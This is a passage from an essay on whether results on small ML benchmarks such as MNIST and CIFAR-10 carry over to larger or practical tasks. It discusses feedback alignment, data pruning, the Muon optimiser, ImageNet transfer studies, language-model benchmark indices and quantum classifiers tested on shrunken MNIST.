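$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j B_{ij}\, f'(\sigma_j)\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}$$

where $E$ is the error, $x_i$ is the layer's $i$-th input, $y_j$ is its $j$-th output, $\sigma_j$ is the weighted sum of inputs behind that output, and $f'$ is the slope of the activation function. In backpropagation, the return weights $B_{ij}$ equal the forward weights. *Feedback alignment* sets them to random numbers and never changes them. It can still work, because the forward weights gradually adjust until the random signals push them in roughly the right direction. *Target propagation* instead trains the return connections to undo each layer's calculation. It starts from the correct answer, works out what each layer should have produced, and adjusts the layer towards that target.

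In *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested these algorithms on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To stay close to biology, they used locally connected networks, which process an image in small patches as convolutional networks do, but with separate weights for each patch. The table gives the share of test images each algorithm misclassified. Unlike the simplified form, the usual form of target propagation still relies on backpropagation for one layer near the output.

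| Training algorithm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1.2% | 32.4% | 71.4% |
| Feedback alignment | 1.3% | 37.4% | 93.1% |
| Target propagation | 1.5% | 39.5% | 98.3% |
| Target propagation, simplified | 2.0% | 46.6% | 99.3% |

The four algorithms ranked in the same order on MNIST as on ImageNet, but their MNIST results didn't show how large the gaps would be on ImageNet. Feedback alignment made nine more mistakes than backpropagation on 10,000 digits, a difference that could easily be luck. On ImageNet, it classified about 7% of images correctly, compared with 29% for backpropagation. Target propagation classified less than 2% correctly, while guessing would score 0.1%.

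All four algorithms learned the MNIST training digits perfectly. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation got fewer than 1% of the training images wrong, while feedback alignment got 17% wrong and the two forms of target propagation got 29% and 43% wrong. The alternatives to backpropagation were worse at learning, but MNIST is so easy to learn that this hardly affected their scores on it.

A weak network can also hide the difference between methods. In fully connected networks, which ignore the layout of an image, feedback alignment misclassified 42.0% of CIFAR-10 images and backpropagation misclassified 41.3%. Switching to locally connected networks lowered backpropagation's error by nine percentage points but feedback alignment's by less than five.

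The ImageNet comparison was less thorough than the others. Bartunov and colleagues started with 60 random settings for each algorithm, as on the smaller datasets, but kept only the most promising one after ten passes through the data, to limit the computing required. This would disadvantage an algorithm that learns slowly at first. Researchers have also spent years adapting network designs to backpropagation, though Bartunov and colleagues had picked their designs for MNIST and CIFAR-10 to suit target propagation. They thought it was too early to conclude that target propagation can't work on ImageNet.

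Bartunov and colleagues argue that doing badly on ImageNet counts against an algorithm as a theory of the brain, even though brains have other advantages, such as structure that evolved over millions of years. Their reason is that people learn many difficult tasks that have little to do with their evolution, so an algorithm that can't cope with difficult tasks is a poor candidate for how they do it.

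A few months later, *Biologically-Plausible Learning Algorithms Can Scale to Large Datasets* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2018) tested sign-symmetry, an algorithm that Bartunov and colleagues had left out. It gives each return weight the same sign as the forward weight but ignores the forward weight's size. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained with sign-symmetry got 37.9% of images wrong, against 33.1% with backpropagation. With AlexNet, sign-symmetry did slightly better than backpropagation, at 47.6% against 49.2%.

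Feedback alignment got 90.5% wrong with the same ResNet-18, so the unusual networks in the earlier study don't explain its failure. Its error rate fell to 73.0% when Xiao and colleagues trained the last layer with backpropagation, but it was still far behind.

In earlier experiments on MNIST and CIFAR, both sign-symmetry and feedback alignment performed comparably to backpropagation. Testing on small datasets therefore identified two promising algorithms without showing which would work on a large one.

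### Discarding training images

More training data usually lowers a network's error, but slowly. The error often follows a power law,

$$\varepsilon = c P^{-\nu}$$

where $P$ is the number of training examples and $c$ and $\nu$ are constants. Cutting the error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data, which corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.18. Many of the extra examples must be nearly redundant, so researchers have looked for rules that pick out the useful ones and discard the rest.

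One such rule, EL2N, keeps the images that are difficult for networks to classify. It briefly trains about ten networks, measures how far their predicted probabilities for each training image are from the correct answer, and keeps the images with the largest average distance. With two classes, a network that gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 is at a distance of 0.14, and one that gives it 0.2 is at 1.13.

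Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, observe that researchers had tested most rules for pruning training data only on variants of MNIST and CIFAR. They tested ten on ImageNet, including two of their own.

| Dataset | Training data needed to match the full set | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | EL2N |
| CIFAR-100 | 75% | EL2N |
| ImageNet | About 80% | Only a few of the ten |

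Most of the rules still did better on ImageNet than discarding images at random, so their success on small datasets was not pure luck. But even the best saved much less than EL2N had on CIFAR-10. The strongest existing rule measures how much more likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image was in its training set, which takes so much computing that it defeats much of the purpose of discarding images. Sorscher and colleagues found a rule that needs less computing and no labels. It sorts the images into clusters by appearance and keeps those furthest from the centre of their cluster. It matched the strongest existing rule as long as it kept at least 70% to 80% of the data.

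ImageNet may contain less to discard because its makers had already filtered out uninformative pictures. The number of images per class probably matters too. CIFAR-100 has 500 per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10, and EL2N could discard only half as large a share of its images. But ImageNet has more than CIFAR-100, roughly 1,300 per class, so class size can't be the whole explanation. All ten rules also made the classes more unequal in size, which lowered accuracy until Sorscher and colleagues corrected for it.

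The researchers had expected the best choice of training examples to depend on the amount of data. In a simplified mathematical model of learning, keeping the hardest examples works best when data is plentiful. Keeping the easiest works better when data is scarce, because a model that hasn't learned the basic patterns gains little from exceptions. They then trained ResNet-18 on different amounts of CIFAR-10 and found the same pattern. Earlier studies had probably missed it because they always started with a large dataset.

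The mathematical model also shows that an imperfect rule limits how much data can usefully be discarded. The rule judges difficulty using an estimate of the boundary between two classes. If that estimate is tilted 10 degrees from the true boundary, discarding more than 76% of a very large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 54%.

The broader prediction did carry over. On CIFAR-10, a collection of house numbers and ImageNet, a good enough rule made the error fall faster than the power law as the selected dataset grew. Results on CIFAR-10 were therefore useful for predicting whether discarding data can work, but a poor basis for choosing a rule. However, *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that rules based on scoring examples can't beat the power law when they keep about 30% of the data or less.

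CIFAR-10 can also make a large dataset look more redundant than it is. Sorscher and colleagues trained networks on half of ImageNet and then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10, where they did as well as networks first trained on all of ImageNet. But matching the full dataset's accuracy on ImageNet itself took about 80% of the images, even with the best rules for choosing them.

### Muon, from CIFAR-10 to language models

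Muon is an optimiser, the part of a training program that turns error signals into changes to the weights. Keller Jordan, who set the 3.29-second CIFAR-10 record, introduced it with six colleagues in 2024.

The weights of a layer form a matrix, and so does the gradient, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect the error. Any such matrix can be written as

$$G = U \Sigma V^\top$$

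where $U$ and $V$ contain directions and $\Sigma$ contains the strength of the gradient in each. Muon replaces $G$ with approximately $UV^\top$, which keeps the directions and makes all the strengths equal. If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a plain gradient step moves the weights 100 times as far in the first direction. Muon moves them about equally far in both.

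Muon's download page on PyPI lists the optimizer's early results. Muon cut the time to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one A100. It also improved the speed record for training a language model to the level of GPT-2 small by a factor of 1.35. The project's GitHub page reports a gain of more than 30% in sample efficiency (how much a network learns from a given amount of data) for less than 3% extra time. Neither page dates the two records, so it is unclear whether Jordan's team used CIFAR-10 or language models to settle on the design.

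In 2025, Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, used Muon to train a language model with 16 billion weights. *Dion* (2025), which introduces a related optimiser, confirms this. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the model learned from 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Moonshot had to make two changes to Muon. It added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and adjusted the size of the updates for each weight matrix.

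The adjustment lets Muon reuse settings that a team has already tuned for AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, now includes Muon, with Jordan's scaling as the default and Moonshot's as an option. By September 2026, *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) had described Muon as increasingly common in the main training stage of large language models.

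Muon's advantage has limits that tests on CIFAR-10 could not have revealed. When Moonshot used it to fine-tune a language model that others had already trained, it did only about as well as AdamW. Muon's extra computation may also be harder to keep small at scale. An earlier estimate put it at 0.5% for a model with 405 billion weights trained on about 16,000 processors. *Dion* points out that this assumes the processors never repeat each other's work, but the existing software for Muon can't avoid such repetition. A speed test on CIFAR-10 doesn't measure the extra computation at that scale, because nobody needs 16,000 processors for CIFAR-10.

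### From web photographs to practical tasks

ImageNet is much larger than CIFAR-10, but researchers collected the images in both from the web. A method that does well on these datasets won't necessarily help a doctor or a farmer.

Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, made an encouraging start. They took 16 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8% and tested them on 12 other datasets, including CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and collections of food, pets, cars and flowers. Because an extra point of accuracy is harder to gain near the maximum, they converted each accuracy $p$ to

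$$\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts about as much as going from 50% to 67%, because both double the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

They then compared each network's average result over the 12 datasets with its ImageNet accuracy. When they trained networks on ImageNet and fine-tuned all the weights on each new dataset, the correlation was 0.96, where 1 would mean a perfect straight line. When they kept the trained weights fixed and fitted only a simple classifier to the network's output, it was 0.99.

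Both figures depend on how the networks were trained. When Kornblith and colleagues trained the same designs from scratch on each new dataset, the correlation fell to 0.55. It was 0.86 for the five larger datasets but only 0.29, too low to rule out chance, for the seven with fewer than 10,000 training images. The 0.99 also held only when every network was trained on ImageNet in the same way. The correlation was not significant for trained versions published by other groups. Four common training choices, which changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point, affected results on other datasets about as much as switching from the worst network to the best.

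In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt noted that all 12 of those datasets came from the web, often through keyword searches. They chose six others that specialists had assembled for a practical purpose. Four came from popular Kaggle contests, each funded by an organisation that wanted the problem solved.

"Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?" tested 19 network designs pretrained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (56.5% accuracy on ImageNet) to ConvNeXt (83.4%), including three vision transformers. For every combination of design and dataset, the study tried many learning rates and weight decay values, along with different optimisers and training schedules. Without this tuning, a newer design might have done badly only because the settings suited an older one.

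Fang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the results on each dataset:

$$\text{score on the practical task} = a + b \times \text{ImageNet accuracy}$$

The slope $b$ is the average number of points gained on the practical task for each extra point on ImageNet. With a slope of 1, progress on ImageNet would carry over in full. The table shows the slopes for networks that score above 70% on ImageNet. The datasets use different measures, but all of them run from 0 to 100.

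| Dataset | Task | Training images | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Protein Atlas | Label proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Caltech Camera Traps | Identify 15 kinds of animal | 14,071 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| SIIM-ISIC Melanoma | Detect skin cancer | 46,372 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava Leaf Disease | Identify four plant diseases or a healthy leaf | 17,118 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
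| APTOS 2019 | Grade diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4 | 2,930 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| EuroSAT | Classify land use from satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

A network that scores ten points higher on ImageNet could be expected to gain about 2.9 points on the protein images, 1.1 on the camera traps, and half a point or less on each of the other four tasks. The results would have looked much better if Fang and colleagues had included the weaker networks, because the early progress from AlexNet to VGG did carry over to these tasks. Later progress on ImageNet mostly didn't improve results on them.

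The correlation, unlike the slope, measures how closely the networks follow the line. On the melanoma images, networks that did better on ImageNet tended to score higher, but only by tiny amounts. On the protein images the average gain was much larger, but individual networks were scattered widely around the line. With 19 networks or fewer, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. None of the six correlations does, so even the two steepest slopes are uncertain.

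The melanoma result also depends on the measure. Fang and colleagues used ROC AUC, as the contest did, because fewer than 9% of the images showed cancer. When the networks were ranked by accuracy, a less suitable measure here, they followed their ImageNet order more closely, which would have made ImageNet seem a better guide.

The camera-trap test was easier than many practical uses because all its test pictures came from cameras that had also taken training pictures. If a park installed a camera in a new place, the method would have to identify animals against an unfamiliar background.

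### Was there any room to improve?

A flat line can be a ceiling effect, as on MNIST and very likely on EuroSAT, where every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5% and most scored over 99%. For the four datasets from Kaggle contests, Fang and colleagues could check for a ceiling against the leaderboards, where many entrants had tried to get the best possible score.

The APTOS contest on eye disease is the clearest case. It scored entries by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if a program always agrees with the clinicians' grades and 0 if it agrees no more than chance would, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The winning entry scored 0.936. Fang and colleagues submitted a ResNet-50 and a newer network, Inception-ResNet v2, after training both with larger images, more varied image alterations and extra data. Both scored 0.896. ResNet-152, which is deeper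 and more accurate on ImageNet than ResNet-50, scored 0.890.

The winning team's own Inception-ResNet v2 reached 0.927 without the other networks in its entry. The design was the same, so the difference must have come from the data and the training. Among other things, the team had used 88,702 images from an earlier contest.

By itself, altering colour and shape more strongly added about 0.03, or three points on a scale of 100. The fitted slope implies that ten extra points on ImageNet would have added a tenth of a point. Results could still improve a lot, but not by switching to newer network designs.

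The cassava contest is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Its winner reported accuracies of 89.5% for EfficientNet-B4, 89.4% for MobileNet (a small network meant for phones) and 88.8% for a vision transformer. Combining the three gave 91.3%, a modest gain of about two points, so evidently none of them alone had reached the highest accuracy the images allow.

The leaderboards don't rule out that some network design could have helped. Kaggle entrants often modify standard designs, for instance by changing how a network summarises its final layer, and some winning entries included such changes. Fang and colleagues tested designs known mainly for doing well on ImageNet. A design that was mediocre on ImageNet but excellent on cassava leaves would probably never have become well known.

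### Why web datasets gave a different answer

The two studies overlap in authors and in the kinds of networks they tested, so their disagreement probably comes mostly from the datasets. Part of it could be statistical. Kornblith and colleagues averaged over 12 datasets, which smooths out their peculiarities and raises the correlation, while Fang and colleagues reported each dataset separately. But Fang and colleagues also found a strong correlation when they repeated the test on CIFAR-10 alone with their own training procedure. Since CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, the small number of classes is also unlikely to explain the disagreement. The training sets were similar in size in the two studies.

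Fang and colleagues suspect that the source of the images matters. When a large network is trained on enough web images, those images probably include something similar to any photograph that a researcher later collects from the web. The network has no such advantage with a photograph of a retina. By a standard measure of the difference between image sets, the six practical datasets were further from ImageNet than the 12 web datasets were.

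But visual similarity doesn't predict the slopes well. Microscope images of proteins look nothing like the images in ImageNet, yet they had the steepest slope, while ordinary photographs of cassava leaves had an almost flat one. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks may help most on tasks with a lot of room for improvement, which would fit the protein images.

Fang and colleagues also tested whether a network's average score on five of the six practical datasets helped predict its score on the sixth, once its ImageNet accuracy was known. It did for every dataset except EuroSAT. For the protein images, camera traps, cassava leaves and eye disease, the average also predicted the order of the networks better than ImageNet accuracy did. A network that does well on eye disease is therefore somewhat more likely to do well on cassava leaves, even though the two tasks seem unrelated.

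Fang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar limits. In several studies of medical images, newer ImageNet networks brought only small gains. Tuggener and colleagues tested 500 network designs in 2021 on a mixture of datasets, some not drawn from the web. ImageNet accuracy predicted accuracy on these datasets poorly when the networks were trained from scratch, and better when they were trained on ImageNet first.

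Networks first trained on broader data did better. Fang and colleagues repeated their tests with versions of CLIP, which had learned from a much larger and more varied set of web images and captions. The largest version, which also takes larger images, beat all the previous networks. A version of the same design that takes images of the usual size beat them on four of the six datasets.

These gains combine the effects of a new design, more data and, in one case, larger pictures. When Fang and colleagues compared networks of the same design, the additional data helped on camera traps, protein images and cassava leaves, but not clearly on the other three. So when more varied training data improves a CIFAR-10 or ImageNet score, the improvement may well carry over to a practical task, but it isn't safe to assume so.

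### Which ideas carried over

Muon cut the time needed to reach 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 3.3 seconds to 2.6. Nearly every recent network can reach 94%, so comparing final accuracies would have shown little difference between methods. The tests of feedback alignment on MNIST did compare final accuracies, which were nearly the same for every algorithm.

After CIFAR-10, and before Moonshot used it on a model with 16 billion weights, Muon also succeeded on a small language model. That test was much closer to the eventual use than CIFAR-10's photographs were. Moonshot kept the underlying idea but still had to modify the original recipe to make it work.

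The rules for discarding data relied on CIFAR-10's large supply of easy, similar images in each class. They have less to discard when a dataset has fewer such images or someone has already removed the uninformative ones. It is less clear what the newer network designs relied on, because they helped with microscope images but not with leaves. The changes that did help on the Kaggle tasks, such as extra images of the same disease and image alterations suited to the camera, were closely tied to the task.

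These explanations are guesses based on a handful of cases that were not chosen at random. People know about Muon's early CIFAR-10 record because Muon later succeeded. If 100 other optimisers had also done well on CIFAR-10 and then failed on language models, most of their inventors would probably not have published the failures. Even if only 5% of improvements on CIFAR-10 carried over, a thousand improvements would produce 50 success stories. The known failures are biased in a different way, because a retest is more likely to attract attention if it overturns a popular method than if it confirms one.

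The studies by Kornblith and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues are better evidence, because they tested a fixed set of networks and reported all the results. But they cover only network designs for image classification, so they can't show how often an optimiser or a rule for discarding data would carry over.

General-purpose language models raise the same question, because researchers rank them by benchmark scores while most people use them for work. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch's own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest index scores. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in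 *We tried to automate Epoch* that these tasks require a model to gather context and use tools, while benchmarks often stick to tasks that are easy to grade. In their October test, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. One organisation's tasks may be no better a guide to other people's work than one image dataset is to other images. A single index can also hide different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and 166 on Epoch's index, with Fable 5.1 ahead on software and GPT-6 Astra ahead on mathematics. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 practical tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law, but found it bad at software engineering.

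## What happens when MNIST is shrunk to suit the method?

Some methods can't run on MNIST in its original form, so researchers change the images to fit. This is common in quantum machine learning, which uses quantum computers, or simulations of them, to learn from examples. Most of its experiments can handle only tens of numbers per example, but an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Researchers therefore shrink the digits, and often drop eight of the ten classes, but still call the result a test on MNIST.

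### Why 784 pixels are too many

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, with probabilities that depend on the qubit's state. In a typical quantum classifier, each input number sets the angle by which one qubit is rotated. A series of further operations, called a circuit, rotates the qubits again and links them. The computer then measures one or more qubits, repeats the procedure many times and bases its answer on the average of the measurements. Training adjusts the angles in the circuit, much as it adjusts the weights of an ordinary neural network.

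With one qubit per pixel, an MNIST digit would need 784 qubits. To simulate $n$ qubits exactly, an ordinary computer generally has to keep track of $2^n$ numbers, which is about a million for 20 qubits and about $10^{236}$ for 784. In *Better than classical?*, Bowles, Ahmed and Schuld (2024) simulated at most 18 qubits. Even with fewer than ten, testing one model on one dataset could take over a day on a computing cluster, because training and tuning repeat the simulation so often.

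Real quantum computers are larger but slow and prone to errors. Tscharke and Debus (2026), in *A Multiclass Quantum Aligned Centroid Kernel*, ran a classifier on 124 qubits of two IBM machines without training it, because one round would have taken about 827 hours. *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers* (2026) reports that a 12-qubit MNIST classifier scored 79.1% in an error-free simulation and 73.8% on a real device, a difference of about four test images.

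Ten qubits can hold all 784 pixels, because their state has 1,024 components. But the two quantum neural networks that stored data this way usually came last in the tests by Bowles and colleagues.

### How the changes void the known baselines

The usual MNIST baselines are for all ten digits at full size. Bowles and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton's figures of about 98.6% accuracy for a simple network that ignores the layout of the pixels and 99.4% for a well-built convolutional network.

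Bowles and colleagues randomly chose 15 papers from 46 that tested quantum classifiers on MNIST between 2018 and mid-2023. More than half of the 15 reduced the images beforehand. Most of the others reduced them within the model, using ordinary network layers in front of the quantum part. Four papers kept all ten digits, and the other 11 used two. Accuracies ranged from 70% to 99.6%. Hinton's figures are of little use in judging these results.

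Using only two of the ten digits raises the accuracy of random guessing from 10% to about 50% and usually makes the task easier. A linear classifier can tell 0 from 1 with almost 100% accuracy, so matching that with a quantum model is a very small achievement. Shrinking the images makes the task harder because it removes information. A common way to do this is principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces the pixels with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. With only two sums per image, the 3s and 5s overlap, and no method could fully separate them. A score of 90% could therefore be poor on one altered version of MNIST and excellent on another.

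Classical processing before a quantum circuit makes it hard to tell which part produced the accuracy. Bausch (2020), in *Recurrent Quantum Neural Networks*, reached 99.2% accuracy on all ten digits with a group of small quantum networks. But a classical program called UMAP had first reduced each image to a few coordinates, and such programs can cluster digits without labels.

Shrinking can also make test images identical to training images. In *Classification with Quantum Neural Networks on Near Term Processors* (2018), Farhi and Neven could easily simulate only 17 qubits, so they shrank the 3s and 6s to 4 by 4 pixels, each black or white. In the training data, 197 patterns then occurred as both a 3 and a 6. No classifier could label every image with these patterns correctly, so Farhi and Neven discarded them all, which removed about 45% of the images. The remaining 6,031 images had only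 1,020 distinct patterns.

Farhi and Neven's quantum network misclassified about 2% of the images. An ordinary network with ten hidden units misclassified less than 1%, though they acknowledged that some of its test images were also in its training data. Bausch estimated that about 70% of the test images in this shrunken version of MNIST also appear in the training set.

The 70% overlap probably comes mostly from making the pixels black or white, though Bowles and colleagues attribute it to the 4-by-4 resolution alone. TensorFlow's *MNIST classification*, a tutorial based on the same experiment, starts with 12,049 training images of 3s and 6s. Shrinking them to 4 by 4 grey pixels leaves 10,387 distinct images, but then turning those pixels black or white leaves only 193.

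| Network | Images | Adjustable parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 4 × 4, black or white | 32 | 89.8% |
| Small ordinary network | 4 × 4, black or white | 37 | 91.6% |
| Convolutional network | 28 × 28, grey | About 1.2 million | 99.95% |

The quantum network is ten points behind the convolutional network but only two behind an ordinary network of similar size given the same images. The two-point gap is uncertain because the ordinary network went through the training data 20 times and the quantum network went through it three times.

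### Twelve quantum models on equal terms

For their own benchmark, Bowles and colleagues narrowed about 3,500 papers down to influential proposals for quantum classifiers and built 12 models from a random selection of these. They tested the models on up to 160 small two-class datasets. Most of the data was artificial, but 42 datasets were reduced versions of MNIST's 3s and 5s, included for comparison with other papers.

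The non-quantum models were a simple neural network, a convolutional network and a support vector machine, all standard versions rather than the best available. Bowles and colleagues searched for good settings for every model, quantum and non-quantum. The search mattered because, on some datasets, the same model could score anywhere from little better than guessing to nearly perfect, depending on its settings.

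The ordinary models came first overall in each of the three groups. The closest quantum competitor often matched the simple neural network and sometimes beat it, but it was itself a neural network with one layer replaced by a quantum circuit. When Bowles and colleagues tested a small example with an ordinary layer in place of that circuit, the network processed the data in much the same way. Most of the quantum models did surprisingly badly on the easiest artificial task, in which a flat boundary separates the classes.

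Bowles and colleagues also removed *entanglement*, the links between qubits that make it impossible to describe each one separately. Without it, a circuit of 15 qubits is just 15 one-qubit circuits, which an ordinary computer can simulate easily. Models without entanglement did as well as or better than most of the others. Removing the entangling operations did not hurt the best quantum model, although it made two others worse. For most of these models, the good scores evidently did not depend on anything that requires a quantum computer.

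All three researchers worked at Xanadu, a quantum-computing company, so the results went against their employer's commercial interest. The study covers only small, error-free simulations, and selecting much-cited proposals favours older designs. It is therefore weak evidence about what larger quantum computers might do.

### Picking the best of twenty

Published papers were much more favourable to quantum models. Bowles and colleagues found 55 papers on quantum machine learning with the word "outperform" in the title or abstract. About 40% claimed that a quantum model had beaten an ordinary one, and only three found that it had not. The search term favours papers that report success, though other terms gave similar results.

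A simulation shows how honest researchers could produce such a literature even if quantum models were usually worse. Suppose the scores of quantum models average 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and those of ordinary models average 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Each of 100 researchers tries 20 quantum models, keeps the best and compares it with one ordinary model. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the average published quantum score is

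$$0.55 + 1.87 \times 0.10 \approx 0.74$$

while the average ordinary score is still 0.65. A quantum model picked at random would beat an ordinary one only about a fifth of the time, but roughly five in six of these researchers would report a quantum win. Trying just four quantum models would be enough to draw level on average. If the researchers also tried 20 ordinary models, the best of those would average about 0.78 and the ordinary models would be ahead again.

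The simulation uses invented numbers, so it doesn't show how much of the literature arose this way. The winning quantum models may still be good at the task. The comparison is misleading because the researchers searched much harder on one side than the other.

### A 2026 study with quantum models ahead

*Do We Really Need Quantum Machine Learning?* (Vhaduri, Gammon and Dibbo, 2026) reports that a quantum support vector machine reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST, against 85% for an ordinary one. A support vector machine classifies a new image by its similarity to training images, which it calculates with a formula called a kernel. In the quantum version, a quantum circuit (simulated in this study) calculates the kernel. Bowles and colleagues ran a similar test.

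| | Bowles and colleagues | Vhaduri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 and 5 | All ten |
| Numbers per image after PCA | 2 to 20 | 2 to 12 |
| Images | 250 for training, 250 for testing | 50 to 1,000, apparently including a quarter for testing |
| Kernel of the ordinary model | Gaussian | Cosine |
| Tuning | Search over settings for every model | No search described |
| Result | Most quantum kernels about level with the ordinary one | Quantum kernel about 5 points ahead with 1,000 images |

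The most important difference is probably the ordinary kernel. A cosine kernel compares only the directions of two lists of numbers, which restricts the possible boundaries between classes. A Gaussian kernel, the usual choice for a support vector machine, depends on the distance between the lists and allows curved boundaries.

The quantum kernel that Vhaduri and colleagues describe is close to a Gaussian one. If each number $x_k$ simply rotates its own qubit, as their description suggests, the similarity of two images $x$ and $x'$ is

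$$K(x,x') = \prod_k \cos^2\!\left(\frac{x_k - x'_k}{2}\right) \approx \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{4}\sum_k (x_k - x'_k)^2\right)$$

The expression on the right is a Gaussian kernel, and the approximation is good when the differences are small. The formula in the middle involves no entanglement, and any laptop can calculate it. The five-point lead may therefore show only that a Gaussian-like kernel suits these digits better than a cosine kernel. Running an ordinary Gaussian kernel on the same images would test this in seconds.

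The lead is also uncertain. If the 1,000 images include the test images, only 250 were used for testing, and the five-point lead is about 12 images, or 1.7 standard errors if the two results were independent. With 50 images, the quantum version did worse.

The study's neural network results also don't support its general claim that quantum models are ahead. The ordinary network scored about 94% and the quantum one about 92.5% after five passes through 60,000 images, with each image reduced to 16 numbers. With 64 numbers, the ordinary network was ahead by less than a percentage point. An ordinary layer compressed the full images for both networks, so the quantum network's scores don't come from a quantum circuit alone. The quantum network took up to 33 hours to train, while the ordinary one took less than three minutes.

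Vhaduri and colleagues also say that the quantum network needs about 94% fewer parameters, which can't be right. When each image is compressed to 64 numbers, the compressing layer that both networks share has 50,240 parameters. The quantum network has 8,192 fewer parameters than the ordinary network, a reduction of at most 14%.

The two studies don't conflict, because Vhaduri and colleagues beat a weak baseline on a small sample, while Bowles and colleagues found no general advantage over a stronger, tuned one. The 2026 review *Non-variational supervised quantum kernel methods* also finds that quantum kernels rarely show a consistent advantage over carefully tuned ordinary ones.

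### Later tests and replies

Researchers still shrink MNIST in different ways. *Quantum Hyperdimensional Computing* (2025) uses only 3s and 6s at 4 by 4 pixels, while *Shot-based quantum encoding* (2026) keeps all ten digits but reduces each image to eight numbers, so their scores can't be compared. *Quantum Recurrent Unit* (2026) reuses the 8-by-8 images of 3s and 5s that Bowles and colleagues published. If enough researchers do the same, that version could become a benchmark with known baselines.

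Shrinking can also put the quantum model at a disadvantage. *Domain-Aware Quantum Circuit for QML* (2025) uses 16-by-16 images for its quantum model and the full 28-by-28 images for the ordinary models it is compared with, so the ordinary models' lead may partly come from their more detailed images.

*Tailor Made Embeddings for Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), a reply to Bowles and colleagues, argues that PCA was limiting the quantum models' performance. It replaces PCA with a network trained to compress images to suit the quantum circuit, and reaches 98.5% accuracy. But an ordinary network given the same compressed images reaches 99.7%, with a fifth as many mistakes.

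Some quantum models can use full-size MNIST images. *Hybrid Quantum-Classical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) reports 97.8% accuracy on them for a model with ten qubits and about 3,900 parameters, which is higher than the ordinary recurrent networks it was compared with. The result is slightly below Hinton's 98.6% for a simple network, a fair comparison because the images are unaltered. It could still be a good result for such a small model.

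Tests on other data have mostly supported the findings of Bowles and colleagues. *Matched but Not Better* (2026) gave quantum and ordinary models the same inputs and tuning budgets on six clinical datasets. The best quantum models came within a set margin of the ordinary ones but never beat them, and they fell behind when the kernel had to be estimated from a realistic number of measurements. In *How Quantum Is the Advantage?* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, an apparent quantum advantage disappeared once the ordinary models received the same preprocessing. On one dataset, however, a simulated four-qubit circuit caught more attacks than the best ordinary model when both were limited to 1% false alarms, though this advantage disappeared with 12 qubits.

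Bermejo, Braccia and colleagues (2024), in *Quantum Convolutional Neural Networks are Effectively Classically Simulable*, suggest that easy test data may explain many of these networks' successes. They wrote a program for ordinary computers that imitates this popular type of quantum network, and it did at least as well as the original on every dataset they tried, with up to 1,024 qubits. The datasets didn't require most of what makes large quantum systems hard to simulate, so the program could leave it out.

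None of this rules out an advantage on much larger problems. *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (2026) proves that a small quantum computer can perform some large classification tasks that an ordinary machine could match only if it were exponentially larger. This advantage in size depends on processing huge amounts of data one sample at a time. A thousand digits reduced to 12 numbers each can't test it, because they fit easily in any phone's memory.

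## Would testing on more datasets solve the problem?

Testing on datasets beyond MNIST and CIFAR-10 usually makes a single paper more convincing. But if researchers each choose their own datasets, a field can end up with hundreds of them and very few results in common. Their scores may then be impossible to compare, as happens when researchers each shrink MNIST in their own way.

### Many datasets, few comparisons

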